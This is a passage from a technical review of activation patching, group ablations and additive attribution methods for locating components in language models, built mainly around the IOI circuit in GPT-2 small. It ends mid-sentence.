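Researchers mostly use patching scores to rank components, so it matters in practice whether NIE and PIE put them in a similar order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every attention head in three small language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B), testing each task on the model in which earlier researchers had studied it. They ran every patch exactly rather than using the usual fast approximations. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

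| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Correlation of NIE and PIE ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word replaces the profession | 0.826 |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17") | 01 replaces the last two digits of the first year | 0.517 |
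| IOI | Three new, unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the rankings agree when the two prompts are similar, because similar prompts produce small changes in activations. They use this to explain why Vig and colleagues saw almost no interaction. The best evidence is the pair of IOI results, where only the corruption differs. The comparison across tasks is weaker evidence because the models differ too. Similar wording is also a poor predictor of agreement, since the greater-than prompts differ by only two digits and still give one of the lowest correlations. The formula depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later layers are, and reading the prompts isn't enough to determine either.

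Heimersheim and Nanda advise choosing narrow differences between prompts for exploratory work, partly because this makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive, which brings the two methods closer together.

A low Spearman correlation could still be harmless, because most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contribute little to any one task, and the coefficient counts rank changes among these heads as much as rank changes among the important ones. The scores of individual heads show whether the important ones are affected.

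### Scores in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged each head's scores over 1,000 pairs of prompts, pairing every IOI sentence with one that had the same template and three new names. When they patched the clean output of the name mover L9H9 into the corrupted run, the logit difference between the original two names rose by 2.575, more than for any other head. When they replaced that output in the clean run, the logit difference fell by only 0.294, which ranks 12th among the heads. INT, the second effect minus the first, is therefore −2.281. L9H9's effect appears to be 89% smaller in the clean run than in the corrupted run.

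Part of the reason is that L9H9's clean output already contains the answer. That output depends on all the clean heads before it, so patching it in also carries over their effects. In the clean run, other heads also write "Mary", and some can compensate if L9H9 is removed, so removing it has little effect. But the negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to, could produce a similar result. "Mary" is missing from the corrupted prompt, so they have nothing to attend to when L9H9 promotes that name. In the clean prompt, they can attend to "Mary" and lower its score. If they lower it less once L9H9 is removed, that also makes the effect of the removal smaller, so a negative INT fits either explanation.

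L9H6, another name mover, has a PIE of 1.085 but an NIE of −0.473. It ranks second of the 144 heads under denoising and 142nd under noising. A researcher who used only noising would therefore conclude that one of the three main name-copying heads harms the task.

The range of scores for each role in the circuit is as follows.

| Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 0.821 to 2.575 | −0.473 to 0.378 | −2.281 to −0.443 |
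| Backup name mover | −0.361 to 0.481 | −0.359 to 0.336 | −0.368 to 0.181 |
| Negative name mover | −1.614 to −0.849 | −1.249 to −0.828 | 0.021 to 0.365 |
| S-inhibition | −0.021 to 0.254 | 0.505 to 1.214 | 0.378 to 1.236 |
| Duplicate token | −0.142 to 0.000 | 0.172 to 0.544 | 0.184 to 0.544 |
| Induction | 0.001 to 0.020 | 0.106 to 1.082 | 0.106 to 1.062 |
| Previous token | −0.008 to 0.001 | 0.059 to 0.451 | 0.067 to 0.451 |

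All three name movers have a negative INT, as expected when other heads duplicate their function. The S-inhibition, duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all have a positive INT, because their signals help only when the rest of the circuit can use them. The induction head L5H5 has the second-highest NIE in the model, at 1.082, and all but 0.020 of it is INT. The negative name movers lower the logit difference in either context, but L10H7 lowers it less when the rest of the model is clean.

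The backup heads are less consistent, partly because some of them don't behave like name movers. Five of the eight have a negative INT, as a backup should, two have a positive INT, and L11H2 has an INT close to zero. PIE also varies so much between prompts that, for 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

INT measures the effect of changing everything around a head at once, but changing a single neighbour can matter far less. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* reports that changing one S-inhibition head altered a name mover's effect by a median of only 2.62%.

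### Ranking by PIE instead

If INT distorts the noising score, we can subtract it and rank heads by PIE. This recovers the heads that noising undervalues. The three name movers take the top three places, and seven of the eight backups are in the top 26, the size of the published circuit. Ranking by NIE puts only two name movers and four backups in the top 26.

But PIE ranks most of the heads that supply the name movers with their signal lower than NIE does. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, while only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE, at 19th. L8H6 ranks first in the whole model by NIE and 133rd by PIE.

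The corrupted prompts make this almost inevitable. These nine heads signal that John is repeated, which steers the name movers towards Mary. A prompt with three new names contains neither Mary nor John, so patching the signal in can redirect attention among the new names but gives the name movers no "Mary" to copy. The logit difference therefore hardly changes. Using more similar prompts with swapped names doesn't solve the problem, because one name still appears twice. A head that only signals the repetition behaves much the same in both runs, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues expect both scores to miss these heads.

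The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 from the published circuit, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. Together, the two lists include 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. The three they miss, L11H2, L10H7 and L11H10, all work against the right answer and come near the bottom of both rankings. A ranking by absolute size would include them. Using both scores recovers more of the circuit than using either one, but it produces a longer list (up to 42 heads). The published circuit is an imperfect standard for this comparison, however, because Wang and colleagues used the same kind of three-name prompts to find it.

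NIE measures whether removing a component from the intact model would change the answer, and PIE measures whether the component can change the answer by itself. A head may score high on one and near zero on the other without any measurement error, so neither is the correct score in general.

### INT as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT instead of trying to remove it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that epidemiologists wrongly treat this term as a nuisance. Acid reflux, for example, inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it is dangerous only while the reflux continues, and its effect is all interaction. High doses of radiation damage the gonads permanently, causing infertility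 even after the exposure ends, so that effect is pure mediation. A doctor would want to know which pattern a disease follows, because it determines whether removing the cause still helps.

Heads in a network differ in the same way: the output of a head like L5H5 matters only alongside the rest of the clean computation, while the output of one like L9H9 can carry the answer into a different context. A large INT of either sign indicates that a head's score depends on the surrounding prompt, and that picking the highest scorers one by one may miss part of the mechanism. Measuring INT also takes fairly little compute. For each pair of prompts, GPT-2 small needs one clean run, one corrupted run and two patched runs for each of its 144 heads. That is 290 runs in total, about twice as many as noising alone.

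INT is much less informative about what the interaction is. It doesn't identify the other components involved, and different relationships can produce the same sign. L10H7 and the induction heads all have a positive INT, although L10H7 lowers task performance and the induction heads raise it. Even among the backup heads, the sign doesn't predict which ones respond when the name movers are ablated.

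The neat patterns by role may also be partly due to the choice of circuit. Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into distinct roles, partly by ablating them in groups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could compare INT with known functions. They caution that when a model spreads a function across many components, INT would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. They present INT as a way to narrow the search over combinations, but it doesn't replace that search.

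A large INT is a good reason to doubt a conclusion, but a small one doesn't prove that the conclusion is safe. Vaidyanathan and colleagues go further when they suggest that INT can show which conclusions are safe without such a search. In the earlier example, where y is 1 if at least two of three components are on, each component's NIE and PIE are both 0, so its INT is also 0. Yet each component decides the outcome when exactly one of the others is on. This effect doesn't show up in INT, which compares only the cases where the other components are all on or all off. To find it, a researcher has to ablate some of the other components and leave the rest intact.

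## What do group ablations reveal that single ablations do not?

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in the IOI circuit through a group ablation. They had found three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and they ablated all three at once to check for other heads with the same function. To their surprise, the model still did the task, with a logit difference only 5% lower.

Wang and colleagues then searched again for heads that affect the logits directly, this time in the model without its name movers. A head's direct effect is the change it causes through its own output while all the other heads keep their original values. Heads that had barely mattered before the knockout now contributed most. The two negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, L10H7, began to help. The researchers labelled eight heads as backups because their direct effect now exceeded 2% and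 they had no other role in the circuit, a choice they called arbitrary.

They couldn't explain how the takeover works or why the model learned it. They guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages redundancy. They thought training was unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but more likely to produce redundancy on a single narrow task.

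In the same study, ablating any one MLP after the first left the model good at the task, but ablating all eleven together made it unable to do the task. A sweep over single components would have made each of those MLPs look dispensable. This doesn't prove that they back each other up, since eleven modest effects could also add up to a failure.

### Testing a circuit for completeness

A circuit can be faithful and still lack its backups, as in the OR gate example. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with a toy example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which can produce the behaviour alone.

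Their remedy was to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and see whether they still agree. Let M be all the heads, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference when only the listed heads work normally. For any subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and a complete circuit should have a low score for every K. In the toy case, let K be the whole of the sub-circuit that the researcher found. The circuit then has nothing left and fails, while the model carries on with the other sub-circuit, so the score is large.

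We can rewrite this in terms of removal effects. Let O be the heads outside the circuit, and define the interaction between two groups in the same way as for two components, I(K, O) = R(K ∪ O) − R(K) − R(O). The circuit without K is the model with both K and O ablated, so the score equals

|R(K ∪ O) − R(K)| = |R(O) + I(K, O)|

Faithfulness measures R(O) alone. Completeness also requires that the outside heads have no large interaction with any part of the circuit.

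There were about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled K in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole roles such as all the name movers, and ran a greedy search that built K one head at a time to maximize the score. The random and role-based subsets gave small scores, but the greedy search found subsets scoring up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference.

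The smaller circuit without backups or negative name movers failed even the easy versions of the test. Removing the name movers from that circuit leaves it with no heads to copy the name, while the full model still has its backups. But under the greedy search, the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the smaller one. The greedy subsets mixed heads from several roles, and most of them couldn't be interpreted. Role-based knockouts confirmed the redundancy that Wang and colleagues already suspected, and the greedy search found large interactions that nobody had hypothesised. A worst-case search will always look worse than an average, but a gap of 87% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

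"Interpretability in the Wild" also used group ablations to test whether each head belonged in the circuit. For each head, the test looked for a set of other heads, usually the others with the same role, whose removal would make removing that head affect the circuit's performance. Every head passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the logit difference.

### When ablating every head costs less than ablating the circuit

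In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues set K to the whole circuit. They ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their activations with those from three-name prompts, averaging over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups' effects added up, ablating all the heads would have an effect of 6.19. The actual effect is 3.68, so the interaction between the groups is −2.52 (the last digit differs because of rounding). Oddly, ablating all the heads does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few strange prompts can't explain it.

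Only attention heads move information between positions, so when every head is ablated with its output from a three-name prompt, no information about Mary or John reaches the final word, and the logit difference should be near zero. Ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 more than ablating every head does, which means that the other 118 heads favour John when the circuit is ablated. When the circuit is intact, the same 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44.

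Components that must all work, like the inputs to an AND gate, interact negatively. But here the group's contribution also changes sign, which an AND gate would not produce. A faithfulness test can't detect this sign change because it ablates the outside heads only while the circuit is intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite a related result by Shi and colleagues (2024), who worked with the edges of the IOI circuit instead of whole heads and found that knocking out the complete model had less effect than knocking out the circuit.

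### Interactions between roles

Ablating smaller groups shows which parts of the circuit depend on each other. The 36 negative interactions between S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply their signal are consistent with a chain, in which ablating one head reduces what the next contributes. The strongest is between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5, at −0.50.

The S-inhibition heads interact with the negative name movers in the opposite direction: all eight pairwise interactions are positive, from +0.11 to the +0.63 already described for L8H6 and L10H7. The single-head diagnostic can't distinguish the induction heads from the negative name movers because both have a positive INT, but their interactions with the S-inhibition heads can.

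The effect of ablating L10H7 also depends on the name movers. Ablating it raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but lowers it by 0.27 when the three name movers are already ablated. This reproduces the reversal that Wang and colleagues saw in the head's direct effect four years earlier.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested pairs of MLPs on the greater-than task. Earlier researchers had described the early MLPs as mostly a chain, and a pure chain should give only negative interactions. Most pairs did interact negatively, but two pairs that included MLP2 did not. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the outcome measure by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects, so the interaction was positive. MLP2 and MLP3 also had a positive interaction. MLP2 therefore partly compensates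 for both of its neighbours, which no earlier study of this circuit had tested the right combinations to detect. All six interactions kept the same sign when the researchers replaced activations with those from a single prompt instead of an average.

### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing one group of heads and measuring the remaining heads again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) turns this into a general score called CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set P, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks every other head by how much more it matters once P is removed.

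To score a head u, they record the logits of every possible next token in four runs: the intact model, the model without u, the model without P, and the model without both. The first two runs give d(u), the change in the logits caused by ablating u in the intact model. The other two give d(u | P), the change caused by ablating u when P is already gone. The score is the growth in the size of that change:

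score(u) = E(d(u | P)) − E(d(u))

For a change v with an entry vᵢ for each token i, the size is

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ discards any shift shared by all the logits, since such a shift doesn't affect the model's probabilities. The weights make likely tokens count for more.

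The subtraction is needed because a head that was always important could also have a large d(u | P). After subtracting, a head whose effect doesn't change scores zero, whether or not it is important.

### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are undetectable without removing anything else. In their construction, q is 1 if the primary path works and 0 if it doesn't, b is the backup's activation, and n is the activation of a head that does nothing. The logits are a fixed part plus

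[q + (1 − q)b] × w

where w is the push towards the right answer. In the intact model, q, b and n are all 1. The factor (1 − q) is then zero, so b has no influence. Ablating b changes nothing, and so does ablating n. The gradient is zero for both as well, so any score that uses only a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must rate them equally. After the primary path is removed, the expression becomes b × w, and ablating b loses the whole of w while ablating n still loses nothing. With on-off values, this is the OR gate from earlier in the report.

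The theorem covers only scores that treat each head separately. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads in the intact model by how closely their output strength correlated with that of the name movers. This ranking alone separated the documented backups from other heads almost as well as CoAx did. Researchers can therefore find signs of a backup in the intact model, but only if they already know which heads to compare it with.

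### One comparison, all orders of interaction

The change in a head's effect also has an exact meaning in terms of the Möbius terms introduced earlier. Let P contain three heads, p, q and r. The effect of removing u after P is

R(pqru) − R(pqr) = m(u) + m(pu) + m(qu) + m(ru) + m(pqu) + m(pru) + m(qru) + m(pqru)

Every term that doesn't involve u appears in both joint effects, so it cancels. Subtracting R(u), which equals m(u), leaves the sum of the other seven terms, which are all the pair, triple and four-way interactions that link u to P. The researcher gets this total without measuring each interaction separately. Gong and colleagues apply this comparison to each logit in turn.

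Terms can cancel each other in a total, and the total doesn't show which member of P the head depends on. For the IOI backups, the higher-order terms seem to matter little, because Gong and colleagues identified the backups nearly as well with only the three pair terms as with the full total.

CoAx gives higher scores to heads whose effects grow in size, which is different from measuring interaction. A head whose effect changes from −0.4 to +0.2 has an interaction of +0.6, but its effect has become smaller. CoAx also tests candidates one at a time, so it can still miss redundant components, as single ablations do. If the outcome is max(a, b, c) and the researcher knows only about a, then b and c both score zero, because either one can still make up for the loss of the other after a is removed.

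### Recovering the backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup (0.5 is chance).

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
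| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx (growth in that size) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since the same comparison with gradients instead of ablations gave an AUC of 0.938. With just 8 backups among the 141 heads, an AUC of 0.941 does not imply high precision, and the top eight heads by CoAx include only four of them.

The benchmark also favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues defined the backups by removing the same three name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone, using heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. This set contained five heads, three of them documented backups, and CoAx reached an AUC of 0.983 on it.

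The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any sufficiently damaging ablation. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output distribution. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This control is the best evidence in the paper that CoAx measures more than fragility.

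The joint damage points the same way. In the intact model, the average logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of single ablations nearly add up to the effect of ablating the whole group. Nearly all the excess comes from the interaction between the two groups when both are removed, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72.

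The eight backups account for only part of the compensation. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads wrote directly towards "Mary" over "John". The name movers contributed 2.52 before they were ablated. After the ablation, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. Just over half of the recovery came from heads outside the backup group, including the negative name movers, which wrote less strongly against "Mary".

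One check that the backups' response matters is to ablate the name movers and then hold the eight backups at their original outputs so that they can't respond. Holding them fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads that CoAx selected lowered it by 0.90, and holding random sets lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread.

### Completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues then used the ranking to repair an incomplete circuit. They measured how much the logit difference changed when they removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit with no backups. The two changes differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, while with random heads added it was about 0.50.

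This test is much narrower than the one Wang and colleagues used, because it removes only one subset, the name movers that CoAx also used to choose the heads. A small gap also doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones. The documented backups leave a gap of 0.30, larger than the gap left by the heads CoAx chose. Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the knockout left the smallest gap, 0.18, but selected only one of the eight backups.

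Gong and colleagues tried to settle this by ablating the name movers together with the chosen heads, then comparing the result with ablating the name movers together with the documented backups. The logit difference departed from the documented knockout's by 0.99 on average for the CoAx heads and 1.24 for random heads, which is not a wide margin. CoAx did better on the full output distribution, where its distance from the documented knockout was about a third of the distance for random heads.

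### Other mechanisms and models

Nobody has documented backup heads in other models as thoroughly, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests. In GPT-2 small, they took primary sets from four roles and measured how much each remaining head repaired the damage, again by holding that head at its original output. CoAx scores correlated positively with repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the growth in a head's effect is at best a weak guide to how much it repairs.

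They also tested eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of random tokens that repeat once. Induction heads let a model predict the second copy from the first. The researchers ablated the four strongest induction heads (the primary set) together with the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest. Across the eight models, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating the primary set with ten random heads.

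Random heads are a weak baseline, though. In three of the eight models, adding the next-strongest induction heads to the ablated group did more damage than adding the CoAx heads, and so did adding the heads with the largest single-ablation effects. Ablating heads chosen by one gradient-based score, computed in the intact model, did slightly more damage on average than ablating the CoAx heads. The experiment measured total damage, which is also high when the added heads were important all along, so these results don't show that CoAx found backups in the other models.

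All of this depends on the primary set, which the analyst has to supply. The set doesn't have to be complete, since a single name mover gives an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out correct ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, a researcher would first have to find the primary components by some other method, and if they are fully redundant, single ablations won't reveal them.

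### Backups that do not respond

Gong and colleagues describe the eight backups as a group that becomes active when the name movers fail. The head-by-head measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't easily fit that description. The table shows how removing each backup changed the logit difference, before and after the three name movers were ablated.

| Head | Behaviour | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
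|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Writes against John | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
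| L11H2 | Favours John | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

When the group is ablated, the effects of three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely increase. The largest change is in L11H2, which normally works against the right answer. This change also appears only when a group is ablated, since ablating L9H9 alone changed L11H2's effect by only 0.008.

The type of ablation probably isn't the main explanation. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero by default, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs with activations from three-name prompts. But when Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with averages, activations from other prompts and random noise of matching size, the AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. Wang and colleagues had also used averages over three-name prompts when they first saw backup heads take over. These results don't fully rule out the explanation,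 since Gong and colleagues took their replacements from ordinary IOI prompts, which still contain a repeated name.

The outcome measure is a more likely explanation. CoAx uses the logits of all 50,257 tokens, and less than 1% of the effect it measures for each backup head lies along the difference between the two names' logits. A head can therefore rise sharply in the CoAx ranking while its effect on that difference does not change.

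It also matters whether researchers measure a head's direct effect or the effect of removing it. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects, with other heads held fixed, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues let every later component react. In Gong and colleagues' data, the backups' direct contribution grew by 1.11 in total after the name movers were removed, but the sum of their separate removal effects grew only from 0.37 to 0.82. Removing all eight backups together, with the name movers already gone, had an effect of 1.02. We would expect this if the backups also partly compensate for one another, so that ablating one still understates its contribution.

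The two papers' averages don't conflict. The mean effect of removing a backup head on the logit difference rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in one paper and from 0.06 to 0.19 in the other, although L11H2 accounts for more than half of the second increase. The papers disagree about whether the label "backup" describes each of the eight heads, and the head-by-head results suggest that it doesn't fit all of them. Running both measures on the same heads with the same replacement values would show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

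### Facts spread over many neurons

Group ablation also matters when studying individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers to study how language models recall facts. They found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron promotes "John" whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or John the Evangelist.

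A researcher who switched off one neuron at a time and recorded only whether the answer was still right would usually conclude that no neuron mattered. But having to remove many neurons to change the answer isn't by itself evidence of redundancy. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits and twenty neurons each contribute 0.25 logits. The lead disappears only when all twenty are removed, even though their effects are purely additive. If the neurons were redundant, the lead would shrink slowly at first and then faster as more were removed. Researchers can't detect this pattern by only counting how many neurons they must remove to change the answer.

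## How well does adding up separate effects predict a joint intervention?

In the IOI circuit, ablating the name movers and their backups together did about twice as much damage as adding up their separate effects would predict. But Gong and colleagues chose those eleven heads because they back each other up. Most sets of components don't, and there are good reasons to expect their effects to add up roughly.

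One reason is that small changes interact weakly. Much as in the earlier curvature formula, halving the changes to two components roughly halves their separate effects but cuts their interaction to about a quarter. Small changes help less as researchers change more components at once, since k components have k separate effects but k(k − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. Ten components have 45 pairs, and a hundred have 4,950. But interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a large set isn't always less additive than a small one.

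### Predicting random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested additivity on models with tens of thousands of components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one input at a time. They ablated a random subset of the components by setting their weights to zero, recorded the output, and repeated this 50,000 to 200,000 times with new subsets. They then fitted the linear model

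predicted output = b + (sum of wᵢ over the components left intact)

where wᵢ is the score of component i and b is a constant. Finally, they compared the predictions with the model's real output on random subsets that they hadn't used for fitting. The output was the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one.

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real outputs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are image classifiers whose components are filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across an image. In GPT-2 and Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, the components are rows of weight matrices, each row far smaller than an attention head.

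| Model | Components | Share ablated when fitting | Share ablated when testing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 10%; 12.5%; 15% | 0.74; 0.70; 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 1%; 2.5%; 5% | 0.89; 0.85; 0.83 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 blocks of 10 weight vectors | 2.5% | 1%; 2.5%; 5% | 0.66; 0.66; 0.58 |

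These are high correlations for networks with so many nonlinear steps. The squared correlation is the share of the variation that an additive model captures, from about a third for Phi-2 at 5% to nearly four fifths for GPT-2 at 1%. Interactions account for the rest. Shah and colleagues always had more subsets than components, so if effects had added exactly, the fit would have recovered the scores and predicted new subsets perfectly, apart from rounding. The unexplained share somewhat overstates the interactions, because they also act as noise during fitting. Correlation also doesn't reflect errors of scale, so predictions that were all half the right size would still score 1.

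The predictions mostly got worse as Shah and colleagues ablated more components. This would be expected, since more components form more pairs that could interact, but in ResNet-18 the larger sets of ablated components also differed more from the sets used for fitting.

An additive model can predict joint interventions better when its scores are fitted than when they come from separate ablations. Shah and colleagues also scored each filter in ResNet-50 by ablating it alone. The sums of those scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real outputs (about 12% of the variation), compared with 0.65 for the fitted scores (about 42%).

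### Why fitted scores can do better than separate effects

The model from earlier in the report, y = 2 max(a, b) + c, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose we remove each component independently with probability p. Removing a lowers y by 2 if b is already gone and by nothing otherwise, so the best-fitting score for a is the average drop, 2p. The same goes for b, while removing c always lowers y by 1. Removing one component at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 1 regardless of p.

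| Chance of removing each component | Fitted score of a and of b | Variation captured by fitted scores | Variation captured by separate removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 84% | 83% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 75% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 88% | 16% |

When each component has a 5% chance of being removed, both kinds of score predict well because a and b are removed together in only one run in 400. A test on small random subsets therefore barely checks for backups. At 75%, the separate removal effects predict badly, but the fitted scores predict better than before because they include most of the interaction. Components a and b are perfect backups at every removal rate, so a good additive fit is weak evidence against redundancy.

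A component that interacts with others has no single correct additive score, because its fitted score depends on how much of the rest of the model is ablated. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for ResNet-50's filters twice, first with 5% of the filters ablated and then with 10%. The first set of scores predicted the effects of small ablations better, and the second predicted those of large ones better.

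### Heavier ablation in vision-language models

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same idea to whole attention heads and ablated far more of them. The researchers asked ten models to name the main object in a picture. To ablate a head, they replaced what it could read from the picture with an average over 100 other pictures. Ablating one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on 80% of the pictures.

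For each picture, they then ablated 10,000 random sets, each containing 75% of the heads, and fitted an additive model to the correct answer's logit. The fitted model explained more than 77% of the variance in held-out sets, on average, in each of the ten models. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method estimates each head's contribution accurately. But in the toy model, fitted scores explain 88% of the variance at the same ablation rate even though two components are perfectly redundant, so Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with a lot of redundancy.

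Their other measurements suggest that the redundancy is real. They ranked heads by fitted score and counted how many they had to restore, starting with every head ablated, to recover 80% of the effect. They also counted how many they had to ablate in the intact model to bring the effect below 20%. They had to ablate many more heads than they had to restore, and the gap widened in larger models, so the remaining heads could evidently make up for some of the loss. If effects added exactly, the two counts would be the same, because a group that supplies 80% of the effect when restored would take away 80% when ablated.

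Kim and colleagues also varied the share of heads they ablated during fitting. When they ablated more than half, the resulting rankings reached either target with fewer heads than rankings from lighter ablation. Similarly, a backup's fitted score in the toy model rises as more of the model is ablated.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared an additive model with one that allows interactions. Most of the experiments masked parts of the input, such as words or image patches, instead of ablating components. As the number of masked examples grew, the additive model stopped improving while the interaction model continued to improve, and on average the interaction model was about 15% to 25% more faithful to the real outputs. More data can't close this gap, because an additive model has no terms for interactions. In a further test on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,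 the researchers could prune more heads using the interaction model than using the additive one.

### Sets that researchers choose for a reason

Researchers usually want to ablate a circuit, or everything outside it, rather than a random set. Additive scores can still help them choose such a set. Shah and colleagues used theirs to find eight filters in ResNet-50 whose joint ablation cut accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy held steady. This kind of selection can work even if the sum of the scores doesn't match the size of the joint effect, as long as the chosen filters' effects go in the same direction when they are ablated together.

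An older experiment by Zhang and Nanda compared those sizes directly. They gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower, corrupted the subject, and restored clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token. They compared the effect of restoring several neighbouring layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. When they corrupted the subject with random noise and measured the probability of the right answer, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

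Measuring effects in probability may explain part of this. Suppose a token has a probability of 1% and two components each add 1 to its logit while nothing else changes. Each alone raises the probability by about 1.7 percentage points, but together they raise it by 5.9, which is 1.8 times the sum, even though they don't interact at all in logits. However, Zhang and Nanda tried other combinations of window size, outcome measure and corruption, including the logit difference, and the joint peak was typically still at least 20% higher.

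Zhang and Nanda suggest that the sum is too small because restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or because the layers jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. Both explanations resemble an AND gate. Double counting of shared paths can't explain the gap, because it would make the sum too large. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and treating a window's score as a property of the whole window.

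### Does one head's effect survive a change in another?

A circuit diagram often reuses a head's score as if it would still hold after an upstream head had changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* proposes a direct test of this assumption, called the four-point transport contrast. Let A be the upstream head and B the downstream one. Y(u, v) is the logit difference when the researcher forces A's output to u and B's output to v, and 0 stands for a head's own clean output (not for a vector of zeros). The contrast is

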